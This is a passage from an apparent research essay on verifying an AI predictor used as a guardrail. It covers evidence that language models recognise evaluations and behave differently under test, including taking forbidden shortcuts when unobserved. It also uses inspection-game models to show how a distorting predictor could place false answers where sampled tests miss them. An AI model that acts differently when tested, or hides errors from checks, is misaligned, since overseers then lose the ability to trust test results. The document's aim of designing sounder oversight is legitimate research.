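Suppose a warehouse robot accepts 200 fixed commands. Its guardrail sends the predictor one question about each command, and engineers have measured how often each command leads to an accident. Whenever the predictor changes, they test all 200 questions in exactly the form the robot uses. They could publish this plan without much risk, because even if the predictor gave false answers on other topics, such as film awards, the robot would never use them.

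The argument depends on six premises:

1. The list includes every decision that depends on the predictor.
2. The tests include every query that can affect those decisions, directly or through other answers.
3. Testers check all of those queries, not only a sample.
4. A wrong answer always fails its test.
5. Errors that are harmless one at a time are harmless together.
6. The predictor gives the same answer in a test as in use.

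All six are plausible for the robot, but they are much harder to defend for a predictor that accepts any statement in ordinary language.

People often use predictions for decisions that nobody listed. Suppose a guardrail blocks answers at a harm probability of 0.05, and a distorter halves the probability whenever the correct value is below that. The guardrail's actions don't change. But if it releases 10,000 answers that each have a 4% chance of causing harm, a manager who uses the halved probabilities to plan emergency staffing will prepare for 200 harms instead of 400. Decision calibration for the guardrail would catch this because it also compares expected with actual loss, but tests that check only for changed actions would miss it. A complete list of decisions would also need to include future ones, such as whether to trust the predictor with a new task.

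Upstream questions are easy to leave out because there are so many. If each answer depends on five others, and each of those on five more, a single harm question depends on 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 others within four steps. A tester with enough outcomes for the harm question can skip all 780, since any upstream error that matters will also make the final answer wrong. Blocked actions have no such outcomes, so the tester has to rely on upstream evidence, and any branch they leave out can hide a distortion.

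Even with a complete list of relevant queries, testers can usually check only a sample. Suppose 100,000 queries can change a listed decision and testers check a random 1,000. If the predictor is wrong on ten of the 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that the sample includes none of them. If each error adds an expected loss of 29, like the earlier answer of 0.005 that should have been 0.30, asking all ten questions once would add 290. If the predictor is wrong on 300 queries, the chance of missing them all falls to about 5%. Random sampling is therefore good at detecting widespread distortion but likely to miss a few large errors. If the distorter knows which 1,000 queries the testers will use, it can also distort any of the other 99,000 without detection. Random and undisclosed tests are meant to prevent this.

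A predictor can also pass tests aimed at a decision while giving wrong answers that mislead the decision-maker. The errors on history and biology questions cancelled out within an action region, and the false answer about whether laboratory steps would work was consistent with every linked answer.

Several small errors can together change a decision that none of them would change alone. In the laboratory example, the correct probability of harm was 0.086 and the threshold was 0.05. Suppose errors in five upstream answers would each lower the estimate by 0.01. No single error would change the action, so a tester who considers them one at a time would classify all five questions as irrelevant. Any four together would lower the estimate to 0.046, which is below the threshold, and the guardrail would release the steps.

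Effects can also add up across people. If two suppliers are almost equally good, an error that leads a buyer to the worse one might increase that buyer's loss by only 0.001. A ranking by value of information would put this question near the bottom for every buyer. But if the predictor steers a million buyers to the worse supplier, their losses total 1,000. That supplier may also come to dominate the market, an effect that no buyer's loss function includes.

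Targeting still makes it much harder for a distorter to hide large, frequent errors on direct harm questions, which are probably the first errors an operator should worry about. But even this depends on the predictor giving the same answers in tests as in use.

### Evidence that models recognise tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars are an example of a system that behaved differently in tests. Regulators measured emissions with a published laboratory procedure, and the company's software ran the full emission controls only when it detected that procedure. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured two Volkswagen models on the road. One emitted about 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the other about 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company in September 2015, and Volkswagen said that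 about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Volkswagen's engineers built this behaviour deliberately, but a language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, a term that doesn't imply consciousness. Much of the evidence shows only that models recognise tests, which by itself doesn't make a test misleading.

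In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked language models which ones came from evaluations. They measured recognition by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random evaluation transcript a higher score than a random transcript from real use. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best of nine frontier models reached 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which carry out tasks with software tools.

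*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated this work with 746 transcripts and 12 models. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on what models recognise spontaneously, because the question draws attention to testing. The bound also holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

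Even with an AUROC of 0.89, a distorter has to distort a smaller share of real queries to keep the same chance of passing as the number of tests grows. Suppose it distorts only the queries it takes for real use, and testers notice every distorted answer they receive. To have an even chance of passing 100 tests, it can mistake only about 0.7% of tests for real use. If its scores for tests and real queries follow bell curves of equal width, it could then distort about 23% of real queries. With 10,000 tests, that falls to about 2%. A forum post, *a framework for eval awareness*, likewise argues that recognising tests doesn't make a model dangerous unless it can also recognise real use reliably and reason well about how reliable its own judgement is.

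Some apparent recognition of tests is only sensitivity to format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 37 models with publicly downloadable weights. On 500 of Needham's chat transcripts, 24 models did better than chance at recognising tests, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714. They then used prompts that separated the format of a question from its purpose, for example by putting ordinary requests into the layout of a benchmark. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and several models that had seemed good at recognising tests did no better than chance. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* similarly reports that probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, responded mostly to the structured layout of benchmarks.

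Signs that a model has recognised a test also rarely appear in its answers. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used probes on six open models. In all six, internal activity distinguished tests from real use, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet on 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness. Testers who count only explicit statements will therefore miss much of this recognition. But the internal difference isn't evidence that a model behaves differently when tested.

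### Evidence that recognition changes behaviour

Researchers can find out whether a model's recognition of a test affects its behaviour by altering that recognition and keeping the task the same. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) did this with three open models in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied reasoning about being tested, then edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken it. They gave each model 150 pairs of harmful requests, such as forging an academic transcript. One request in each pair named a real institution and the other named an invented one. The table shows how often the models carried out the requests that named real institutions.

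| Model | Unedited | More test awareness | Less test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

This is evidence that test awareness changes behaviour, but the direction depends on the model. Reducing test awareness roughly doubled harmful compliance in Qwen3, so a test that Qwen3 recognises could make it look safer than it is. In QwQ and Distill-Qwen, test awareness increased harmful compliance, perhaps because the models treated the requests as having no real consequences. Testers therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that every model behaves better when it recognises a test.

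Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of tests made misaligned actions more likely in some scenarios, a worrying effect recounted in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint post from Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) also conclude that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results.

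System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now include measurements of this kind. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's behavioural audit transcripts, a judge using evidence from the model's internal activity concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't tell how far to adjust the audit's conclusions.

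A small experiment on the related model Fable 5.2 suggests that it behaves better when told it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, and added a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% and 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and the author calls it very tentative. The added line was also far more explicit than anything a careful tester would include.

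OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction, with models doing worse in a test than in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six scored lower in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

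Much of the gap seems to come from what the models thought the test measured. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly identified the goal, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought the test measured resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warnings as part of an attack. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test and real cases match only approximately and that six models is a small sample. Still, their result suggests that a recognisable test can make a model look worse simply because the model misunderstands it.

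Telling models whether anyone is monitoring them can also change their answers. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule requiring them to set aside a value such as sympathy. When told that somebody might monitor their answers, the models followed the rule more often, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The researchers worded the rules differently for each value, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording.

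Other results suggest that many models barely respond. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above one percentage point, and other work in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour. Nayan and colleagues compared measures of recognition, behaviour change and the effect of altering internal activity, and found a significant correlation in only one of 15 pairs. A high recognition score is therefore a reason to check whether a model's behaviour changes, but it can't replace that check.

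There is less evidence about test plans that models learn from published documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained to write Python type hints, a harmless coding habit, in evaluations but not in ordinary use. The model treats any interaction with a fictional evaluation company as a test. The paper also cites evidence that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, without mentioning that knowledge. A published test plan could plausibly have a similar effect, but a model trained to react to tests is weak evidence of how often this happens by accident.

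### How far this applies to a stateless predictor

The experiments above tested chat models and agents. The Scientist AI predictor is stateless, so its answer depends only on the query and its context, not on earlier queries. If a tester submits the same query that a guardrail would submit in use, the answer will be the same, except for any random variation in the slower method that samples intermediate statements. The predictor can therefore treat tests differently only if test queries look different from real ones.

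Chat models also depend only on their input, but an agent's input may include hours of conversation and tool output, which hold many more clues about whether the situation is real than a short true-or-false question usually does. This may be why the models Needham tested could tell tests from real use more easily in agent transcripts than in the rest. Short questions lose some of their advantage if the guardrail adds long documents to the context, or if testers write questions that users would never ask.

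Recognition itself would probably carry over. Heidari and colleagues found a distinction between tests and real use in two Olmo models trained only to predict text, and later training as assistants strengthened it. Nayan and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions raised their AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17. An accurate predictor should also be able to estimate the probability that a given query is a test, since that is a fact about the world.

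The reason to act on that estimate may not apply to the Scientist AI. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* attributes goal-like behaviour in language models to imitation of people who have goals and to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving results. The Scientist AI is meant to avoid the first by treating most human writing as evidence that somebody made a claim, and the second through its consequence-invariant training. The design gives a plausible reason to expect less strategic behaviour than in the agents above, but researchers have not yet tested this in a complete system. The gaps of up to 50 points in chat models are not estimates for such a predictor.

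Even a predictor with no goal could answer tests differently from real queries. If developers train it mostly on questions laid out like benchmarks, it may be more accurate on those than on the untidy queries it receives in use. A tester who used the same layout would then overestimate its accuracy in use.

Even an honest predictor could give a misleading test result. Suppose a set of instructions has an 8% chance of leading to harm if a real user receives it, and the guardrail blocks at 5%. A tester asks for the probability that harm will follow, and the predictor correctly assigns a 90% chance that the query is a test whose answer nobody will use. The correct probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.8%, so the guardrail allows the instructions. The tester might conclude that the guardrail is too lenient, although it would block the same instructions for an obviously real user. The tester can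 avoid this problem by asking for the probability of harm if a real user receives the answer.

The feedback channel still applies in full, because it doesn't require recognition or goals. Bengio and colleagues ban feedback from deployment, but their ban doesn't cover failed coherence tests in the laboratory, and the training process is supposed to remove inconsistencies. Developers who respect the ban could therefore still fix the errors they find in tests and leave most of the others in place.

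## Random and undisclosed test allocation

Errors can collect only in places that stay untested. A tester can prevent this by drawing the tests at random and keeping the draw secret until the predictor has answered. But a uniform draw would rarely reach the few queries that matter most, so the tester has to set each query's chance of selection. The tester can take a rule for this from inspection games, a branch of game theory that began with arms control.

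### A game with three queries

Suppose a predictor answers three queries each day, about a toxin, a piece of malware and a scam. A false answer adds a loss of 10 for the toxin, 6 for the malware and 2 for the scam. The tester can check one answer a day, and a check always reveals a false answer in time to prevent the loss. Assume that a distorter falsifies one answer a day, wherever the expected loss is largest. The distorter knows how likely each query is to be checked, but not which one will be checked that day.

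If an unchecked false answer to query i adds a loss of dᵢ and the tester checks that query with probability pᵢ, a false answer adds an expected loss of dᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The tester's worst case is the largest of these expected losses over the three queries.

| Plan | Chance of a check (toxin, malware, scam) | Expected loss from falsifying each | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always check the toxin | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 2 | 6 |
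| Uniform | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 6.67, 4, 1.33 | 6.67 |
| In proportion to damage | 0.556, 0.333, 0.111 | 4.44, 4, 1.78 | 4.44 |
| Best plan | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 3.75, 3.75, 2 | 3.75 |

Uniform testing does worse than always checking the toxin, so randomness alone doesn't help. The best plan follows from asking how low the tester can push the worst case. To keep it at or below some level v, every query needs dᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ v, which means

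pᵢ ≥ 1 − v/dᵢ

Queries with a damage of v or less need no checks. As v falls, the required probabilities rise, and the lowest possible v is the one at which they add up to the number of tests available. With m tests spread over k queries, this gives

v = (k − m) / Σ(1/dᵢ)

For the toxin and malware queries, v = 1 / (1/10 + 1/6) = 3.75. Including the scam query would give v = 2.61, which is more than the scam's damage of 2. Its probability of being checked would then have to be negative, so the tester should leave it out. The rule is equalising because every query the tester might check has the same expected loss. If one had a higher expected loss, the distorter would choose it, and the tester could do better by moving some probability there.

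No plan can do better than 3.75, because the distorter can randomise too. If it falsifies the malware answer 62.5% of the time and the toxin answer 37.5% of the time, checking the toxin answer leaves expected damage of 0.625 × 6 = 3.75, and checking the malware answer leaves 0.375 × 10 = 3.75. The distorter mostly uses the less damaging query because the tester checks that query less often.

The scam query starts to be checked once the tester can run about 1.47 checks a day on average. With two checks a day, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.78 and 0.35, and the worst case is 1.30.

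### Several false answers at once

If the distorter can falsify several answers on the same day, the best plan changes and depends on what the operator does after a failed test. The operator might withdraw the predictor, which prevents all of that day's losses, or correct only the answer that failed. The table shows the worst case for each plan.

| Plan | One false answer a day | Several, operator withdraws the predictor | Several, operator corrects one answer |
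|---|---|---|---|
| Always check the toxin | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Uniform | 6.67 | 6.67 | 12 |
| In proportion to damage | 4.44 | 4.44 | 10.22 |
| 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 3.75 | 5 | 9.5 |

If a failed check leads to withdrawal, the best plan is to test in proportion to damage. If p is the chance of checking the toxin answer, falsifying only that answer adds an expected loss of 10(1 − p), and falsifying the other two adds 8p. Both losses are about 4.44 when p is 10/18, and any other value of p makes one of them larger. The plan that was best against a single false answer is now weaker, because under it the distorter can also falsify the scam answer at no extra risk.

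If the operator corrects only the answer that failed, the distorter has no reason to hold back and falsifies all three answers. The tester then saves the most by always checking the toxin. An operator should therefore decide what will happen after a failed test before anyone sets the test probabilities.

### Imperfect detection

Real tests miss some false answers. If a check on query i detects a false answer with probability rᵢ, the expected loss from falsifying the answer becomes dᵢ(1 − rᵢpᵢ), and the required probability of checking the query becomes (1 − v/dᵢ)/rᵢ.

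Suppose the distorter again falsifies one answer a day and every check detects 80% of false answers. The best probabilities are then about 0.69 for the toxin and 0.31 for the malware, and the worst case rises to 4.5. As detection weakens, the tester should check the most damaging query more often. At a detection rate of 40% or less, the best plan is to check the toxin every day, even though this is completely predictable, because falsifying the toxin answer still adds at least as much as falsifying the malware answer.

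Detection rates may also differ. If a check detects only half of the false answers about the toxin but all of those about the malware, 91% of the checks should go to the toxin, and the worst case is 5.45. Coherence tests cannot detect a coherent distortion, so no allocation of them helps against one.

A tester who can test the same target repeatedly must also decide whether to concentrate tests on one target or spread them across several. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* studies this choice for an inspector with two parties to watch. If each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, the inspector should spread the effort over both parties. If each extra unit adds more, the inspector should pick one party at random and put all the effort there.

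Both patterns can occur with a predictor. If independent tests each detect half of the false answers, a second test raises detection only from 50% to 75%, so spreading the tests is better. With coherence tests, concentrating the queries can be better. In the earlier example of three candidates for one seat, a tester needs all six answers, three about single candidates and three about pairs, to find the incoherence, because any five of them are coherent. If the tester has six queries and two such groups of statements, asking three about each group will find nothing. Choosing one group by coin toss and asking all six queries about it will detect an incoherence in either group with probability 1/2.

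### Arms control and airport patrols

The mathematician Melvin Dresher helped start this field at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), he considered an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line or seismic events that could be secret nuclear tests. Unlike ordinary sampling theory, which takes the population as given, his model allows for the possibility that the inspected party has tampered with it to make a violation harder to detect.

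von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, generalises a game of Dresher's in which the inspected party can count the inspector's visits. Suppose there is one visit in three weeks, an undetected violation gains 1 and a detected one loses 1. If each week is equally likely to get the visit, the inspected party can wait for it to pass and then violate. That works whenever the visit comes in week one or two, for an expected gain of 0.67. The inspector does better with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%, which limit the gain to 0.5.

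A company that supplies a stateless predictor can count tests even though the predictor can't. If a regulator audits every company exactly once a year, a company whose audit is over knows it won't be tested again until the next year. The regulator should therefore keep some chance of a further test after each audit.

In von Stengel's version, the inspected party may violate several times, for different rewards. The inspector's best inspection probabilities depend only on how many periods and inspections remain, not on how many violations have already succeeded. Inspectors and people who test predictors seldom learn about violations they missed, so a rule that required that number would be hard to use.

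*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later work and treats inspection as a statistical test on data that the inspected party can manipulate. It also describes "leadership", in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. In von Stengel's game, this commitment benefits the inspector because the inspected party then acts legally as long as the inspector has inspections left.

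Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using similar ideas in August 2007. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that draws random schedules for vehicle checkpoints and, since November 2007, for patrols with dogs. The airport had too few officers to watch every road and terminal, and attackers could learn a fixed schedule by observing it. ARMOR is therefore designed for an attacker who knows the probabilities but not where the checkpoints will be on a given day. It gives more weight to places where an attack would do more damage.

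Committing first can be an advantage even though the other side sees the commitment. In a small example from Pita and colleagues, a player gets a payoff of 2 when both sides move at the same time. If that player first commits to tossing a coin between two actions, the other side responds differently and the player gets 3.5. A tester can likewise publish the probabilities of choosing each test, as long as it keeps the draw secret.

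ARMOR also allows for several types of attacker with different aims. A tester may be just as unsure what a distorter would gain from each false answer. Pita and colleagues claim only that the program makes the best use of a fixed number of officers if its estimates of losses and gains are accurate. The police gave very positive feedback after six months, but that is weak evidence about deterrence, because nobody can count the attacks the schedule prevented.

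### Announcing what the tests cover

Keeping the draw secret isn't always best for someone who wants to deter misconduct. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares exams with speed traps and argues that incentives should be concentrated on people who find the desired behaviour hard. For pupils who find learning hard, this means announcing exactly what the exam will cover.

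The same reasoning can apply to a company that supplies guardrails. Suppose its product covers ten topics, a regulator can test four of them a year, and the company neglects any topic with less than an 80% chance of being tested. If the regulator picks four at random from all ten, each topic has a 40% chance and the company neglects them all. If the regulator announces five topics and picks four at random from those, each of the five has an 80% chance and the company neglects only the other five. But if a 30% chance were enough to prevent neglect, picking from all ten would protect every topic, while announcing five would leave the other five neglected.

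*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) gives the general rule that a person commits an offence if the gain from it is greater than the chance of a check multiplied by the penalty. In the paper's example, half of 100 citizens would never offend, the other half offend unless they are certain of being caught, and police can check 50 people. Checking 50 people at random deters nobody, so half the population offends. If police instead announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, who make up half of each group, only a quarter of the population offends.

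A curve can show how the share of people who offend varies with the chance of a check. If police split the population into two groups with different chances, the overall offending rate lies on a straight line between two points on that curve. The split reduces offending if the line runs below the curve. A third group adds nothing, since two points are enough to reach the lowest possible line. When the budget grows, police should enlarge the heavily checked group and keep each group's chance of a check the same. With 51 checks in the example, they should move one more citizen into the checked group, which reduces the offending rate from 25% to 24.5%.

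Eeckhout and colleagues criticise Lazear's plan because it gives the rest of the material no chance of being tested, which is usually worse than giving it a small chance. They suggest telling pupils that some topics are less likely to be tested, without ruling them out.

Eeckhout and colleagues' evidence comes from the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, where police announced which stretch of motorway they would watch and during which six hours. They kept the direction of travel and the exact position of the radar secret, so that drivers couldn't slow down only beside the machine. On one motorway, the estimated chance of a check was about 20% on announced stretches and 0.8% elsewhere, but this large difference had a fairly modest effect on speeding. After adjusting for traffic, time of day and other conditions, Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that announcements reduced the share of drivers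 who sped by 5% to 15.5% on that road, and by 2% to 4% on the motorway where drivers responded least.

The theory only applies if offenders can't move between groups. Citizens can't change their eye colour, but the distorter in the three-query game can switch from the toxin to the malware, so announcing daily checks on the toxin would still leave a loss of 6. A company that decides separately how much care to take over each topic is less likely to shift its neglect from one topic to another, so an announcement may help. A regulator could then follow the Belgian police by publishing the topics it will test, hiding the questions and keeping a few tests for everything else.

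### The price of breadth

When distortion is rare, finding it outside the announced topics takes many tests. If 100 of 1,000,000 answers are false, a test chosen uniformly at random finds a false answer with probability 0.0001. The chance that n such tests all miss is 0.9999ⁿ, so it takes about 30,000 tests to reduce that chance to 5%. If all 100 false answers are among 2,000 targeted queries, each test has a 5% chance of finding one, and 59 tests are enough. But if the tester targets the wrong queries, even testing all 2,000 will find none.

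As a rule of thumb, 95% detection takes about three tests divided by the share of false answers. The table shows how much that share matters when the tester has 300 uniform tests:

| Share of answers that are false | Chance that 300 uniform tests find at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 26% |
| 1% | 95% |

Testing more broadly also produces more false alarms. Suppose a test wrongly raises an alarm on one correct answer in a thousand. The 30,000 uniform tests would find an average of three false answers and raise about 30 false alarms, each of which somebody has to investigate. The 59 targeted tests would also find about three false answers, with only a 6% chance of any false alarm. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms, which makes it doubtful that an inspector's gain is always the inspected party's loss. In *Statistical Criteria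 for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) consider inspections that can raise false alarms. They assume that the inspector announces plausible procedures in advance, and argue that the inspected party will then normally comply.

The equalising rule can also divide a budget between targeted and broad tests. Suppose a tester has 1,000 tests, and a distorter can falsify 100 answers, either among the 2,000 critical queries or among the other 998,000. If nobody notices, the total loss is 100 if the false answers are among the critical queries and 1 if they are among the others. Finding a single false answer prevents the whole loss.

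About 90 critical tests reduce the expected loss from distorting critical queries from 100 to just under 1. More critical tests alone would barely improve the worst case, because the distorter would switch to the other queries. The rule therefore assigns about 92 tests to critical queries and 908 to the rest. Those 908 tests use nine-tenths of the budget but lower the worst-case loss only from about 1 to 0.91, so a tester who could use them elsewhere might reasonably do so.

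This result depends heavily on the assumption that distortion outside the critical set does little damage. If distortion there could also add a loss of 100, the best allocation would make nearly all 1,000 tests broad, and the worst-case loss would still be about 90. Even the best allocation therefore can't make up for not knowing where serious damage could occur.

Broad tests become more useful over time if each round draws fresh queries and the predictor stays the same. A tester who runs 300 uniform tests a week will have run 30,000 after 100 weeks. A company that replaces its predictor every three months never gathers that much evidence about any one version, though results from an old version may still suggest where a new one will fail.

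### Hiding which queries are tests

All these plans depend on tests looking like any other query, but language models can often tell the difference, as the previous section showed. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld solved this problem for certain numerical programs in the early 1990s by checking each answer with queries that individually look random.

Suppose a program should multiply a whole number from 0 to 100 by 7 and return the remainder after division by 101. To check its answer for 15, the tester picks a random number r from the same range, asks for the answers for r and 15 − r (adding 101 if that is negative), adds them, and takes the remainder after division by 101. The result should match the program's answer for 15. Each query is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so neither one alone reveals that the tester is checking 15. If the program is wrong only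 about 15 and one other number, at most 4 of the 101 possible values of r give a wrong result.

The method works because multiplication lets the tester rebuild one answer from two random ones. A tester can't rebuild the probability that a recipe leads to harm from answers to random questions about other matters. The linked queries in a coherence test also share the original's subject, and an odd conjunction may stand out. A design such as the Scientist AI has an advantage here if its slower method involves regular queries about intermediate statements in ordinary use, because a tester's upstream questions would then resemble those queries.

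A more general method is to choose the tests after the predictor has answered. The operator stores every answer from ordinary use, and the tester later draws some at random for experts to check. The predictor can't have treated those queries differently, because nobody had yet chosen them. If the tester checks one answer in a thousand, the chance of finding a distortion is 50% after about 700 false answers and 95% after about 3,000. For the most dangerous subjects, the tester might check one in ten, which reduces these numbers to 7 and 29. Even that rate is too slow if a single false answer could cause a catastrophe, unless experts check the answer before anyone acts on it.

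Some tests have to use prepared questions, such as questions about toxins whose answers are known. Testers can keep these out of training data and write new ones for each round, but this takes a lot of work, since testing 20 versions of a predictor on 300 new questions each requires 6,000 questions. Coherence tests are easier to renew because a program can generate them from templates, though a predictor may learn to recognise the template even when the statements are new.

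If testers have to reuse a set, they should limit what developers learn from it. Suppose a predictor gets 5% of questions wrong and has to answer all 300 correctly to pass. Its chance of passing by luck is 0.95^300, or about 2 in 10 million. If developers hear only "pass" or "fail" and have no other information about the questions, the chance that any of ten such versions passes is at most about 2 in a million. But if testers return the roughly 15 questions that the first version got wrong, developers can correct those answers alone. The next version passes while still getting almost 5% of other questions wrong.

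Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to improve the predictor, because they need examples of its failures. Testers can keep one set of questions for repairs and another for deciding whether to deploy, and retire any question once they have shown it to developers.

Testers can also wait until the predictor is final to choose the loss function. The predictor that swapped its chemistry and software forecasts fails only at thresholds between 0.02 and 0.06. Developers who know that the test will use 0.10 have no reason to fix the swap. If the tester instead picks a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 0.10, the test has a 40% chance of exposing it. With stored forecasts and outcomes, the tester can try many thresholds on the same data, allowing for the extra chance of a false alarm. These should always include the threshold the operator uses.

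### A predictor that doesn't choose

The distorter in an inspection game knows the test probabilities and responds in the most damaging way. A predictor that has learned to estimate probabilities may do neither. Its errors may come from gaps in the data and stay in the same places whatever the tester does, and the threat of a penalty can't deter it. The penalty may still influence the developers, so deterrence theory often fits them better than it fits the predictor.

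If errors don't respond to tests, randomising wastes some of the testing budget. Suppose the false answer in the three-query example is equally likely to be about the toxin, the malware or the scam. Always checking the toxin then leaves an average loss of (6 + 2)/3 = 2.67, while the equalising plan leaves (3.75 + 3.75 + 2)/3 = 3.17. The equalising plan therefore raises the average loss by 0.50 but lowers the worst case from 6 to 3.75. It is the better choice if the tester thinks there is more than about an 18% chance that the false answer will be on whichever query the tests leave with the largest loss.

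Repeating a test is also pointless if the first test would have found any fixed error. The tester could check the toxin, malware and scam on successive days and find any fixed error by the third. Over the same three days, the equalising plan would miss a false answer about the malware 24% of the time and always miss one about the scam. A fixed order is dangerous only if the errors can move in response to it.

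Selection by developers lies between these two cases. When the company in the previous section kept the version that did best on chemistry, errors became relatively more common on software, but much less so than if a distorter had placed them. The selection didn't move any errors from chemistry to software. The worst case in the game is probably too pessimistic for this kind of predictor.

Testers can measure how much a predictor's errors depend on where they test. Eeckhout and colleagues could estimate deterrence because police chose the announced stretches of road more or less at random, so a difference in speeding, after adjusting for conditions, reflected the checks. A tester could similarly divide comparable topics at random into two groups, test one heavily and the other lightly through several rounds of retraining, and ask the predictor 1,000 new questions from each group. If it got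 5 wrong in the heavily tested group and 20 wrong in the other, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference, and the tester should move some of the budget to random tests elsewhere.
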